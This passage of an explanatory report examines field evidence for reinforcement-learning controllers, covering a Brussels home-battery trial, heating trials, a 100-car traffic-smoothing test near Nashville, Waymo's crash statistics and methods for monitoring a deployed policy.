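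where *E*<sup>in</sup> and *E*<sup>out</sup> are the energy bought and sold in kWh, the two *p* terms are the supplier's prices in euros per kWh, and 0.114 covers transport, distribution and other charges on each kWh bought. The last term, *z*, is the €1 penalty for a correction by the safety layer. Under RL, a house spent an average of €4.50 a day on electricity, so one correction cost the agent as much reward as about five hours of ordinary consumption.

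### Higher bills under RL

| | RL | Fixed rules | TreeC | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity cost | €216.1 | €171.7 | €171.7 | €172.8 |
| Cost in simulation | €208.6 | €166.6 | €169.9 | €157.8 |
| Bought from the grid | 991.7 kWh | 595.3 kWh | 638.6 kWh | 694.9 kWh |
| Sold to the grid | 458.3 kWh | 91.3 kWh | 142.2 kWh | 190.5 kWh |
| Energy above the grid limit | 593.9 Wh | 408.4 Wh | 27.1 Wh | 295.5 Wh |

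The costs of fixed rules, TreeC and MPC were within €1.1 of one another. Differences in schedule alone changed the cost by up to €1.6 in the perfect-forecast calculation, so the test can't rank these three. RL cost about a quarter more, a gap far too large to be due to the schedule.

The RL agents bought 396 kWh more than the fixed rules did and sold 367 kWh more. A household pays a charge of 11.4 cents on each kWh it buys and doesn't get it back when it sells. On the extra 396 kWh, this charge comes to €45, almost exactly the difference between the two bills. The extra trading also appears to have wasted energy in the batteries, since net consumption was 29 kWh higher.

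Some of this buying and selling took place within the same quarter-hour. The RL agent held the battery's power constant for 15 minutes at a time, so the house could buy electricity when a cloud passed and sell it when the sun returned. The rule-based controller adjusted the battery continuously. If the meter had offset purchases against sales within each quarter-hour, the RL bill would have been €8.9 lower and the rule-based bill only €0.5 lower. The bill under MPC, which also held the battery's power constant, would have been €2.7 lower. Ruddick and colleagues suggest having the battery hold the grid power at a chosen level instead. This would help any controller that plans in 15-minute steps, whether or not it uses learning.

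The researchers attribute the poor RL result mainly to a lack of training. Each agent made only 1,152 decisions during its twelve days in a house. In an earlier simulation study that they cite, RL needed about 18.6 weeks to reach 95% of MPC's performance and about two years to match it. There were some signs of progress in Brussels, though twelve days are too few to tell learning from chance. In three of the houses, the gap between the agent's daily reward and that of MPC with perfect forecasts shrank by an average of 2.5 to 4.3 cents a day. In the fourth, it grew by 0.7 cents a day, partly because of one very bad day near the end.

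More time would not have cured the low discount factor or the missing peak charge in the reward, both described earlier.

The researchers also estimated what the learning would cost a household. Over its 12 days, RL cost €10.8 more per house than the other methods, or 90 cents a day. If this loss shrank steadily to zero over two years, the total would be about €334. They think this could be cheaper than paying an engineer to set up MPC, but fixed rules need no engineer or two-year learning period, and they cost no more than MPC in the test. A controller with perfect forecasts would have saved about 70 cents a day compared with the rules, and at that rate would take about 16 months to earn back €334. Savings may be smaller in other homes. *Multi-energy community energy management* (Ruddick, 2025) reports that MPC with perfect forecasts saved an average of €177 a year in the simulated Belgian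 homes mentioned earlier, which had no batteries.

### Nineteen lost days

The test took 67 days to produce 48 usable ones. The researchers discarded the other 19 for the following reasons.

| Cause | Days lost |
|---|---|
| Breaker on the heater circuit in house 2 tripped because its rating was too low | 6 |
| Battery in house 4 stopped responding when full, and the first repair failed | 3 |
| Battery in house 1 stopped responding until someone intervened | 2 |
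| Main breaker in house 3 tripped | 2 |
| Grid meter in house 1 malfunctioned | 2 |
| Server restarted and interrupted the control program | 2 |
| Software error stopped the control program | 2 |

Ruddick and colleagues do not say which controller was running in either house when its breaker tripped, so the trips cannot be attributed to RL. Most of the other causes were unrelated to how a controller chose its actions. They still matter to householders, because a battery that needs a manual restart could sit idle for weeks in a home that no research team monitors.

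The trip in house 3 exposed an error in the safety layer. The layer limited active power, which is the power that does useful work, such as heating a room. A breaker responds to current, and in a circuit with alternating current the two don't always correspond. If the current rises and falls slightly out of step with the voltage, some energy flows into the equipment and back out again in every cycle. This exchange, called reactive power, does no useful work, but the current that carries it still heats the wires and the breaker. Apparent power, measured in volt-amperes, accounts for both:

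$$S = V I = \sqrt{P^2 + Q^2}$$

Here *V* is the voltage, *I* the current, *P* the active power and *Q* the reactive power. The house's limit was 9.2 kilovolt-amperes (kVA), which is 40 amperes at 230 volts. Measurements at the breaker showed that the house reached this limit at an active power of about 8.7 kW. The reactive power was therefore

$$Q = \sqrt{9.2^2 - 8.7^2} \approx 3.0$$

kilovolt-amperes. The ratio of active to apparent power, called the power factor, was 8.7/9.2, or 0.946.

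The safety layer assumed a power factor of 1, so it allowed the house to draw 9.2 kW. At the actual power factor of 0.946, this was 9.7 kVA, or about 42 amperes. A breaker usually tolerates a 6% overload for some time, but in house 3 the overload lasted long enough to trip it.

The reactive power came from the heaters that stood in for the appliances and the car charger. A plain electric heater draws almost none, so the dimmers that controlled the heaters probably caused it. A real home might therefore have a smaller error, but its power factor would still change as appliances switched on and off. On 21 May, after 40 of the 67 days, the researchers changed the layer to limit apparent power. They also lowered the limit in the MPC controller and the simulation from 9.2 to 8.7 kW.

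The same wrong limit of 9.2 kW applied to all four controllers, and the simulation couldn't have revealed the error because it used that limit too. The violation figures also count only active power above 9.2 kW, so they would not have included a house drawing 9 kW through an overloaded breaker.

### Why the houses exceeded the limit

The recorded violations were small. The RL total of 593.9 watt-hours is 0.06% of the energy the agents bought, equivalent to an excess of 500 watts for about 70 minutes over the whole test. Much of it came from the safety layer's faulty model of nearly empty batteries. The heaters also contributed, because their output varied with the weather and how long they had been on, which caused errors of 150 to 200 watts.

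The RL agents made these errors worse by trying to charge the battery and the car at high power together. As they learned, they also began to empty the battery early in the test day, which started at 15:00. The program then had to refill it before the next switch, sometimes while the car was charging. The fixed rules caused the same problem and triggered the safety layer more often than any other controller. An ordinary household doesn't need a full battery at 15:00, so some of these violations wouldn't occur in normal use.

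Even TreeC, with its slower car charging, needed correcting during about half an hour of unusually high household demand.

The layer ran about 829,000 times for each controller and failed to produce an answer in 0.03% of runs, which amounts to roughly 20 minutes in 48 days. The researchers found no clear cause but suspect that the optimisation program was unstable.

### Errors in the conventional controller and the decision tree

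MPC should have done better than the fixed rules. In simulation it cost €157.8, the lowest of the four, but in the houses it cost €172.8. The researchers examined three days with large differences and found a programming error behind each:

- On one day, a car began charging at the moment of the 15:00 switch, and the program did not pass this information to MPC in time. The simulated controller discharged the battery to offset the car's demand, but the real one did not. The difference was €4.8.
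- A measuring device failed for 20 hours, and the data later reached the forecasting program in the wrong order. It predicted 300 to 400 watts of solar power in the middle of the night, so MPC charged the car too fast. This day cost €2.2 more than in simulation.
- In the simulation, the program corrected any forecast that had the car leaving after 15:00. The researchers had forgotten to include this correction in the real controller, which cost €1.7.

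All three errors raised the monthly peak charge. When the researchers reproduced them in the simulation, the simulated cost rose to €165, which accounts for about half the gap. They say the errors would have been hard to notice without a simulation for comparison. A safety layer wouldn't have caught them either, because a schedule can stay within every electrical limit and still be expensive.

TreeC's problem was its training data, which covered January to March. For each house, a search program tested a million decision trees in simulation on this data, and the researchers chose the best result from five searches. The tree for house 1 charged the battery when electricity was near its lowest price of the day, and otherwise stored surplus solar power for later use. The tree for house 3 followed the usual solar rule until midnight and then charged the battery until 15:00.

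Charging overnight may make sense in winter, when the panels are unlikely to fill the battery. From April to June, it meant buying electricity to fill a battery that solar power could have filled for free. This is a clear example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and in use. Perfect forecasts would have cut the cost of TreeC's control by 33% in house 3, compared with 10% to 15% in the other houses. The researchers could see the cause by reading the tree. When they replaced the tree's battery strategy with the usual solar rule in a simulation, the total cost fell by €10.5.

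That correction would have given TreeC the lowest bill of the four, at about €161, and an MPC controller without the programming errors might have cost about €165. The fixed rules did equally well in the actual test partly because they needed no forecasts or training data and so avoided both kinds of error. But these corrections were made in hindsight, and a household would have paid the higher bills until someone found the mistakes.

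The simulation predicted costs well, apart from the mistakes that the researchers identified. With the MPC errors included, its predictions differed from the real bill by 1% to 4.5% for every controller. It was much less useful for predicting failures because it included neither the reactive power nor the batteries that stopped responding.

### What 48 days can establish

The rotation makes the test fairly good evidence about average costs, at least in spring and under this tariff. Assessing rare failures would take a much longer test. If a controller had completed its 48 days without a failure, the 3/*n* rule would give a 95% upper bound of 3/48, or about 6%, on its daily chance of failure, which would still allow one failure every 16 days on average.

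The actual record is weaker evidence than this hypothetical one. The researchers selected the 48 days after excluding any day when a breaker tripped, data were missing or the battery was not full at 15:00. Every controller also exceeded the grid limit at some point. The test therefore can't provide a reliable rate of breaker trips for RL or any of the other controllers.

### Trials in other buildings

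Most other physical trials in homes have used RL for heating or cooling, where a bad decision is more likely to make people uncomfortable than to overload a connection. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, used RL and MPC for a month each to adjust the thermostat setting of a heat pump in an occupied house in Indiana. After allowing for the weather, RL used 20.9% less energy than a constant setting would have and MPC used 18.1% less.

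The 95% confidence intervals for the savings were wide (2.6% to 38.3% for RL and 4.4% to 30.9% for MPC), so the trial doesn't show which controller saved more. RL kept the house cooler, which probably accounts for part of its saving. The occupants reported discomfort three times under RL, once while the controller was still adapting and twice about halfway through the month. MPC kept them acceptably comfortable.

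This trial supports the argument that RL can save engineering work. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that sensors and commissioning in a new house would take about four days with either method, and that the control software would take about five more days for MPC but only two for RL. Their RL controller learned from past data without a detailed simulator, although it learned a simple physical model of the house and used it to plan. The estimate assumes that the method already works. The existing method the team had intended to use proved unworkable in the house, and they had to modify it substantially.

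Before their own trial, Mulayim and colleagues knew of only four published field tests of RL-controlled heating or cooling in residential buildings, totaling 43 test days. The table lists these four tests and the Indiana and Brussels trials by year of publication.

| Trial | What RL controlled | Test days | Training before the test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven, 2016 | Air system in a test room, on or off | 3 | 15 days of learning on site | Cooling coincided better with solar output |
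| Knoxville, 2020 | Air conditioning, high or low setting | 5 | In a simulator | 11–21% lower cost than in a simulated comparison |
| Dübendorf, 2022 | Floor heating, with an emulated electric car | 5 | In a simulator | 27% less energy |
| Brussels, 2024 | Home battery and emulated car charger | 48 | Imitation of fixed rules | About 26% higher cost than fixed rules |
| Dübendorf, 2025 | Ceiling heating | 30 | In a simulator | 26–32% less energy with no loss of comfort |
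| Indiana, 2025 | Heat pump thermostat | 30 | Imitation from past data | 20.9% less energy, three reports of discomfort |

The two Swiss trials used a residential unit in a demonstration building in Dübendorf, probably NEST, which is on the campus of the research institute Empa (*Circular economy meets building automation*, 2023). That study ran heating control software on discarded smartphones in NEST and shows one difficulty of working with real occupants. When they opened the windows, the temperature fell below the comfort range, and neither the controller nor the heating system could prevent it.

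There have been other trials besides the 43 days. Ruddick and colleagues describe a four-week trial in eight residential buildings, in which a conventional controller overrode any RL action that might have made the homes uncomfortable. They also cite a trial of water heating in 19 Dutch houses, with a reported 20% gain in efficiency based on measurements in five of them. At FLEXLAB, a test facility in Berkeley, California, an RL controller trained in a simulator calibrated to the building managed a battery, heating and cooling for three weeks and reportedly cut costs by up to 39.6%.

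RL looks much better in most of these trials than it did in Brussels, but the baselines differ. Using less energy than a constant thermostat setting is easier than beating a rule that already stores surplus solar power. Several of the successful controllers had also learned mostly in a simulator, whereas the Brussels agents were still experimenting when the researchers measured their costs.

The safeguards differed too. In Knoxville, RL could only choose between a high and a low temperature setting, so the designers could limit its effects by choosing both settings sensibly. In Indiana, RL controlled the heat pump through its thermostat rather than switching the equipment directly. Ruddick and colleagues argue that earlier trials that trained RL directly in buildings used overrides that were too crude and hard to adapt to other systems. They designed their own safety layer to make smaller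 corrections.

Another candidate for a physical trial is the Green Village, a test site at Delft University of Technology. *Reinforcement Learning for Multicarrier Energy Management* (Andrés Rodríguez de Trío, 2025) presents an RL controller for a house there with solar panels, a battery, an electric car, a heat pump and heat storage. On test data, its grid costs were 4% higher than the existing MPC controller's, but it met the car's charging needs more reliably. The thesis describes the controller as ready for deployment and leaves further tests of its efficiency and safety until after deployment.

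The Brussels houses had no residents to change their plans or complain, and Ruddick names a trial with real users as the next step.

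## Evidence from public roads

Evidence from public roads comes from experiments, in which researchers choose the cars, route and controller, and from the records of commercial fleets. Experiments are short, but researchers can report exactly how they trained the controller. Fleets cover hundreds of millions of miles, but their owners disclose little about how they trained theirs.

### One hundred cars near Nashville

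In dense traffic, a driver who brakes slightly can make the next driver brake harder, until cars further back stop for no visible reason. A car that leaves a larger gap can slow down gently and keep this stop-and-go wave from growing. The CIRCLES Consortium, a group of American universities, tried this with 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville from 14 to 18 November 2022 (Vanderbilt University, *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*). Software controlled the cars' speed, and people steered. The consortium trained more than 150 drivers, who followed two fixed routes around a section where almost 300 roadside cameras recorded the traffic (*Control of multi-agent systems*, 2023).

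In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) describe training the RL controllers with recordings from an instrumented car on the same motorway, including its speed and the gap to the car ahead. In their one-lane simulator, the leading vehicle replayed a recording, an RL-controlled car followed it, and simulated human drivers came behind. The researchers set these drivers' behaviour so that waves grew along the line, as they do in real traffic. They trained the policy with PPO, one of the algorithms from the home energy benchmarks described earlier.

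An early version of the controller set the car's acceleration directly. Its reward at each step was

$$r_t = -\frac{c_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E^i_t - c_2\,a_t^2 - c_3\,\mathbf{1}\big[h_t \notin [h^{\min}_t, h^{\max}_t]\big] - c_4\,\frac{h_t}{v_t}$$

where *E* is the fuel used by the RL car and each of the *n* − 1 cars behind it, *a* the acceleration, *h* the gap ahead, *v* the speed and each *c* a fixed weight. The third term is a penalty for letting the gap become too small or too large. The last term, which applies only when the car is moving and the gap exceeds 10 metres, discourages long gaps. Without some limit on the gap, the policy could have saved the most fuel by stopping. The researchers also smoothed their fuel model, because training might otherwise have exploited the gear changes of one particular vehicle.

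Two overrides enforced the limits on the gap. If it grew too long, at least 120 metres, the car accelerated. If it fell below

$$h^{\min} = 6\left[v\left(1+\tfrac{4}{30}\right) + 1 - v_{\text{lead}}\right]$$

the car braked at 3 m/s². With both cars travelling at 30 m/s, this minimum is 30 metres, which is less than the 39 metres that the braking formula in the section on proofs required of a car with good brakes. Jang and colleagues describe the override as a soft constraint that improved training, and relied on other protection in the real cars.

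The version they used on the motorway had less direct control. It chose the speed and gap settings of the car's own adaptive cruise control, which worked the accelerator and brakes. The thermostat similarly limited RL in the Indiana heating trial.

The policy also received target speeds from a central server, whose traffic data were about three minutes old and averaged over stretches of 500 to 800 metres. The cars did not communicate with one another.

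The motorway controller combined separate policies for low and high speeds. In simulated free-flowing traffic, the low-speed policy improved fuel economy by about a third, mostly by driving more than a quarter slower. The researchers used the high-speed policy in those conditions, which left fuel economy unchanged. Optimising for fuel economy alone would have produced a car too slow for most people to want to drive or follow.

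### How firm the fuel saving is

Before the road test, Jang and colleagues simulated traffic in which 4% of vehicles used their controller. In a bottleneck, average fuel economy rose from 33.6 to 34.6 miles per gallon. In a stop-and-go wave, it rose from 37.9 to between 46.0 and 49.2, depending on how the server set the target speeds. Each scenario replayed a single recorded drive, so the results don't show how much the saving varies from day to day.

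Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* claims that in the road test, automated cars making up about 5% of the traffic smoothed waves and reduced fuel consumption for every vehicle. This is the consortium's own conclusion, and it is hard to check. Each rush hour happens only once, so researchers have to compare it with other mornings or with simulated traffic. They also have to estimate the surrounding cars' fuel consumption from their movements.

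Even a firm saving would be hard to attribute to RL, because accounts of the test differ on which algorithms it used. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes it as RL on 100 vehicles, but *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, the consortium's own account, refers to "various control algorithms". INFORMS (2023) also describes a variety of algorithms, in a mixed fleet of Nissans, Toyotas and Cadillacs.

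Controllers without RL can smooth traffic too. On the Wednesday of the test week, researchers drove a single Toyota with a hand-designed controller through dense traffic on the same motorway. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that the controller locally dissipated a stop-and-go wave. In an earlier experiment on a circular track, one car following a hand-written rule cut fuel consumption by 20% to 40%. The Nashville test therefore shows that an RL policy can run in ordinary cars in heavy traffic, but it is weak evidence that RL smooths traffic better than simpler methods.

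It is even weaker evidence about crashes. If all 100 cars had driven 100 miles on each of the five days, they would have covered 50,000 miles. At the human rate in the RAND report, about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the expected number of injuries over that distance is 0.04. Even a controller several times as dangerous as a human driver would almost certainly have gone the week without an injury.

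### Which companies say they use RL

Fleets cover the necessary distances, but what outsiders know about RL in their software comes mainly from the companies. In August 2025, Momenta (2025) announced that the Buick Electra L7 would be SAIC-GM's first car with R6, Momenta's driver-assistance software. It called R6 the first mass-produced system in China to use RL in an end-to-end network, one that handles everything from perception to planning. Momenta says that R6 draws on more than 3 billion kilometres of driving data and 70 million selected clips, but in the same announcement it describes the model as learning from "tens of millions of kilometers", so it is unclear how much driving data was used in training.

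Momenta (2026) gives more detail about R7, which entered mass production in April 2026. The company trains a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop, on recorded driving. It then uses this model as a simulator in which to train the policy by RL. Momenta says the policy goes through tens of millions of simulated developments and that the aim is to outperform people in rare, extreme situations. The evidence at the launch consisted of demonstrations, including one in which the car predicted the fall of an apple.

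More than 800,000 cars had Momenta's software by then, up from nearly 300,000 a year earlier. That total covers all its products, and most of the cars must have left the factory with older software, since R7 had only just entered production. Neither announcement gives the distance driven with the system switched on or the number of crashes.

Waymo also trains its driving software by RL in simulation, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. A program called the Critic evaluates the software's driving, and training rewards or penalises the software accordingly. Waymo also generates better alternatives to poor decisions made on real trips and trains the software on these alternatives. It then uses large "teacher" networks to train smaller "student" networks that can run in the car. RL is therefore one of several methods used to produce the policy that drives passengers,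 and Waymo doesn't say how much each contributes.

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end networks that turn sensor data into steering commands. A developer can train such a network by imitation, RL or both, so a description of its structure doesn't show whether RL was used.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes by far the most detailed record among these companies. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Safety Impact* compares the number of crashes these cars had, regardless of fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

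The crash counts in this table are calculated from Waymo's percentages and differences. Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals for its comparisons. The approximate intervals here treat the human crash rate as exact and account only for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes.

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
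| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The interval for serious crashes is the widest because it is based on only three events. If the true average over this distance were as high as 8.8 such crashes, a fleet would still have a 2.5% chance of recording three or fewer. Even 8.8 is far below 58, so chance alone can't explain the difference.

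The reduction in injury crashes varies greatly by type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 human drivers would have had, and 7 involving pedestrians instead of 93. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes and about a sixth of those expected from human drivers.

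The totals do not separate crashes in which a Waymo hit the car in front from those in which another driver hit the Waymo. Crashes that opened an airbag in the Waymo were 95% rarer than expected, a larger reduction than for crashes that opened an airbag in any vehicle. Front airbags usually open in the striking car, so other drivers may often have run into Waymo's cars. If abrupt or unexpected braking contributed to those crashes, it would be a weakness in the driving policy even if the other driver was legally at fault.

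*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving, using data from every American operator that reports driverless crashes. This method doesn't require mileage data, but it can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall. Like Waymo's research, the paper finds that junction and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. Both rely on crash reports from the operators, so the agreement is a check on Waymo's analysis more than on its data.

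Earlier comparisons gave similar results. Over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes than in the human benchmark. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85% reduction in serious crashes at about 56 million miles. Waymo's update at 170 million miles put that reduction at 92%, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% at 220 million. Each total includes all the earlier miles, so these aren't independent confirmations. The last three percentages, 92%, 94% and 95%, all fit a total of three serious crashes over a growing distance.

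The recorded number of serious crashes could rise without any new crash, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if police classify it that way in their report, and marks the outcome as unknown until it obtains the report. Ten more serious crashes would still leave a reduction of about 78%.

### Is the human benchmark fair?

Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of them. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

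The choice of benchmark also explains most of the differences between cities. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human rates were 6.71 and 2.49, so the reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Waymo adjusts the human rates towards the districts where its cars drive most. This makes sense because dense districts have more crashes, but it means the size of each reduction depends partly on the adjustment. The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

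A stricter comparison would use only sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Car age is easier to account for. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety equipment, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Liability claims also depend more on fault than Waymo's crash counts do, which makes them a useful second measure, though the study was not independent of Waymo.

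Some of Waymo's trips have nobody in the car, so there is no occupant to injure. Empty cars can't explain the reduction in airbag crashes, because airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

The largest gap in the record is that it covers only some kinds of driving. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways because its cars have driven too few miles on them, and none of the cities it covers has much snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results are limited evidence of how the cars would perform on a rural road at night or in a new city in winter.

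Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and doesn't yet report a separate death rate. Its mileage almost matches the earlier benchmark of 272 million miles without a death, but the company doesn't claim to have met it. It says its mileage is too small to show a significant difference in fatal crashes.

The raw data are public, and peer-reviewed journals have published the methods, so outsiders can repeat the calculations with a different benchmark. If the crash counts are accurate, only a very large error in the human crash rates would reverse the conclusion for city streets.

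### Why supervised records are harder to read

No comparable figures exist for Momenta's cars, and the American crash reports on supervised systems contain much less information. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems as well as driverless cars. Most of the Level 2 reports concern Tesla, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Crash counts without mileage don't show which company has the higher crash rate. For example, a company with 1,000 crashes in 2 billion miles has half the crash rate of one with 100 crashes in 100 million miles.

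The human crash rate depends on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 vehicles crashed per million miles because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company that counts each of its own cars in a crash should compare its rate with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make its cars look about 1.8 times as dangerous as they are.

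Suppose a company did publish the mileage and the crashes. The driver would still make the result hard to interpret. If the software makes *e* dangerous errors per million miles and the driver corrects a share *c* of them, the crash rate is

$$e(1-c) + h$$

where *h* is the rate of crashes that the driver causes, for example by grabbing the wheel when the software was about to do the right thing. Very different systems can produce the same record, as this example shows with *h* set to zero:

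| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors per million miles | 100 | 10 |
| Share the driver corrects | 99% | 90% |
| Crashes per million miles with a driver | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes per million miles without one | 100 | 10 |

System B makes a tenth as many errors, but its drivers pay less attention because they rarely have to intervene. Improving the software may therefore leave the crash rate unchanged. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes, however, could reduce crashes without any change to the policy.

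Drivers also choose where to switch the system on. For example, cars might crash once per million miles on motorways and four times on city streets, whether or not the system is on. If 80% of the miles with the system on are on motorways, compared with 30% of the miles with it off, the overall rates are 1.6 and 3.1 crashes per million miles, so the system appears to nearly halve crashes even though it has no effect. Publishing crashes and miles separately for each type of road would remove this error, although drivers may still avoid using the system in rain or roadworks.

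Handovers also make crashes hard to count. A driver who sees trouble often takes control a second or two before impact, so a strict count would record the system as off during the crash. A fair count has to include crashes shortly after a takeover, and companies that use different time limits can't compare their totals.

### Isolating the effect of RL

Even with no human driver to account for, Waymo's record reflects the whole system, including the training, the lidar, the maps, the separate layer that checks planned paths, and the remote staff who advise cars in ambiguous situations. Waymo also pools data from all its software versions, because separating them would leave too few crashes in each group. The record therefore can't show whether RL prevented crashes, caused some that imitation learning would have avoided, or made no difference.

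To find out, a company would have to train two versions that differed only in whether they included the RL stage, assign them to cars at random and compare the results. The number of miles that each version needs, in millions, is approximately

$$m \approx 7.8\,\frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)^2}$$

where λ₁ and λ₂ are their crash rates per million miles. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for one version and half that for the other, each would have to drive 70 million miles. If RL cut the rate by 20%, each would need about 527 million.

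Waymo's cars drove roughly 50 million miles from April through June 2026. At that pace, detecting a halving would take about eight months, and detecting a 20% reduction would take about five years. A company that updates its software regularly would not keep two versions unchanged for that long, and if it had good reason to believe one was safer, it could hardly justify running the other.

Comparing rates of hard braking, short gaps and traffic violations would give results sooner, because these events can occur thousands of times for every injury. The company would first have to show with its crash data that they predict injuries. Developers can also run both versions through the same simulated scenarios, though the doubts about simulators described earlier still apply. A randomized comparison over a few million miles, with published rates of these events for both versions, would provide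 more evidence about RL than any fleet has disclosed.

Supervised fleets have an advantage in such a test because they are large. Momenta's 800,000 cars would cover 4 billion miles a year if each drove 5,000 miles with the system on. Randomly assigning software versions to the cars could reveal a 20% difference in injury crashes within months, if injury-crash rates were similar to Waymo's. The result would apply to the software and its drivers together, which is still what a buyer of a supervised car needs to know.

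Home batteries make the experiment much easier. A manufacturer could switch each house between a rule and an RL policy from day to day, as the Brussels researchers did, and compare the bills after a season. A household that gets the worse policy loses a few euros. Manufacturers already have the connected batteries to do this.

### Can supervised miles justify removing the driver?

Waymo and its rivals disagree about whether a company can reach driverless operation by improving a supervised system. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* calls this route "a false summit". Waymo argues that a supervising human unconsciously handles situations that the software would otherwise have to resolve, and that no amount of simulated or supervised driving reproduces what happens when the car drives without a supervisor.

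This argument suits Waymo's business, since few competitors have a long driverless record. Axios agrees, and adds that Waymo's experience gives its view weight but doesn't settle the debate, because rapid progress in AI may still open a faster route. Waymo relied heavily on manual driving data in its early years, so its own history supports the narrower claim that manually driven miles help to build a driverless system but don't establish that it is safe.

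Momenta takes the opposing view and expects large amounts of driving data, combined with simulation, to cover the rare cases. It sells supervised systems to carmakers in more than ten countries and regions and is working with ride-hailing companies on driverless taxis. It describes a "flywheel" in which more cars supply more data, which improves the software. Its 3 billion kilometres of driving data are about seven times the distance that Waymo's cars have driven without a driver. An event that happens once in 100 million miles would occur about 19 times in Momenta's data and three times in Waymo's. The policy can then practise responding to such events in simulation.

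Collecting more driving data helps with things that cameras can record, such as unusual vehicles, roadworks and the habits of local drivers. It helps less with the consequences of the policy's own mistakes, because the record of the software's driving ends when a driver expects trouble and takes over.

A log of takeovers can narrow the uncertainty. Suppose a supervised fleet drives 10 million miles without a crash, with one takeover every 1,000 miles. The software handled the rest of the driving by itself, so without a driver it would have crashed between zero and 10,000 times, depending on how many of the 10,000 takeovers prevented a crash. The upper figure is 1,000 crashes per million miles, about 300 times the human rate. If engineers reconstruct each takeover in simulation and find that only one in 1,000 prevented a crash, the estimate falls to one crash per million miles, which is better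 than the human rate.

That estimate depends on how well the simulator predicts the seconds after each takeover, and on whether drivers used the system in the same places and weather that the future taxis will face. If a company published its takeovers and reconstructions, outsiders could judge both. The company would still need to check the predicted crash rate by operating without drivers, starting with a few cars on easy roads.

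## Monitoring and explaining a policy in use

Monitoring can reveal that a policy is operating in conditions unlike those in its training, and an explanation can help engineers work out why it chose a particular action. Both are harder with a neural network than with a list of rules. A network returns an action for any input, and by default it does not indicate when an input is unlike its training data.

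### What a monitor can track

The most direct monitoring method, out-of-distribution detection, compares each input with the training data. If a household buys a second electric car, demand may rise to levels absent from the training data, and a monitor can measure how far each reading lies from the nearest readings in that data. This method misses faults in which each reading looks normal by itself. If a meter reports the state of charge ten minutes late, for example, each value is plausible but doesn't match the battery's recent charging or discharging.

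*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) instead uses a model trained on normal operation to predict the next few observations. The monitor's score rises when the actual observations differ from the predictions. Another method trains several models on different samples of the same data and measures how much their predictions disagree. The models tend to agree where the training data were plentiful, so disagreement is a rough sign of uncertainty.

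Another signal is how often the safety layer corrects the policy. Suppose the layer normally corrects two of a battery controller's 96 decisions a day. If corrections were independent, a day with eight or more would happen by chance about once in two and a half years, so such a day would be worth investigating. In practice, corrections cluster on cold evenings when the car is charging, so a sensible alarm level would be higher.

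Slow changes are easier to find by adding up small errors. A monitor can recalculate what each day should have cost, given the actual weather, prices and demand, and keep a running total

$$g_t = \max(0,\ g_{t-1} + e_t - k)$$

where *e* is the amount by which the day's real cost exceeded the calculated one and *k* is an allowance for ordinary error. With *k* at 10 cents, a fault that adds 30 cents a day brings the total to €1 after five days, although no single day would look unusual. The Brussels researchers found their programming errors by a similar comparison between real and simulated costs.

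### Whether the alarm comes in time

Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen abnormal moment a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC does not measure whether the alarm comes early enough to prevent harm.

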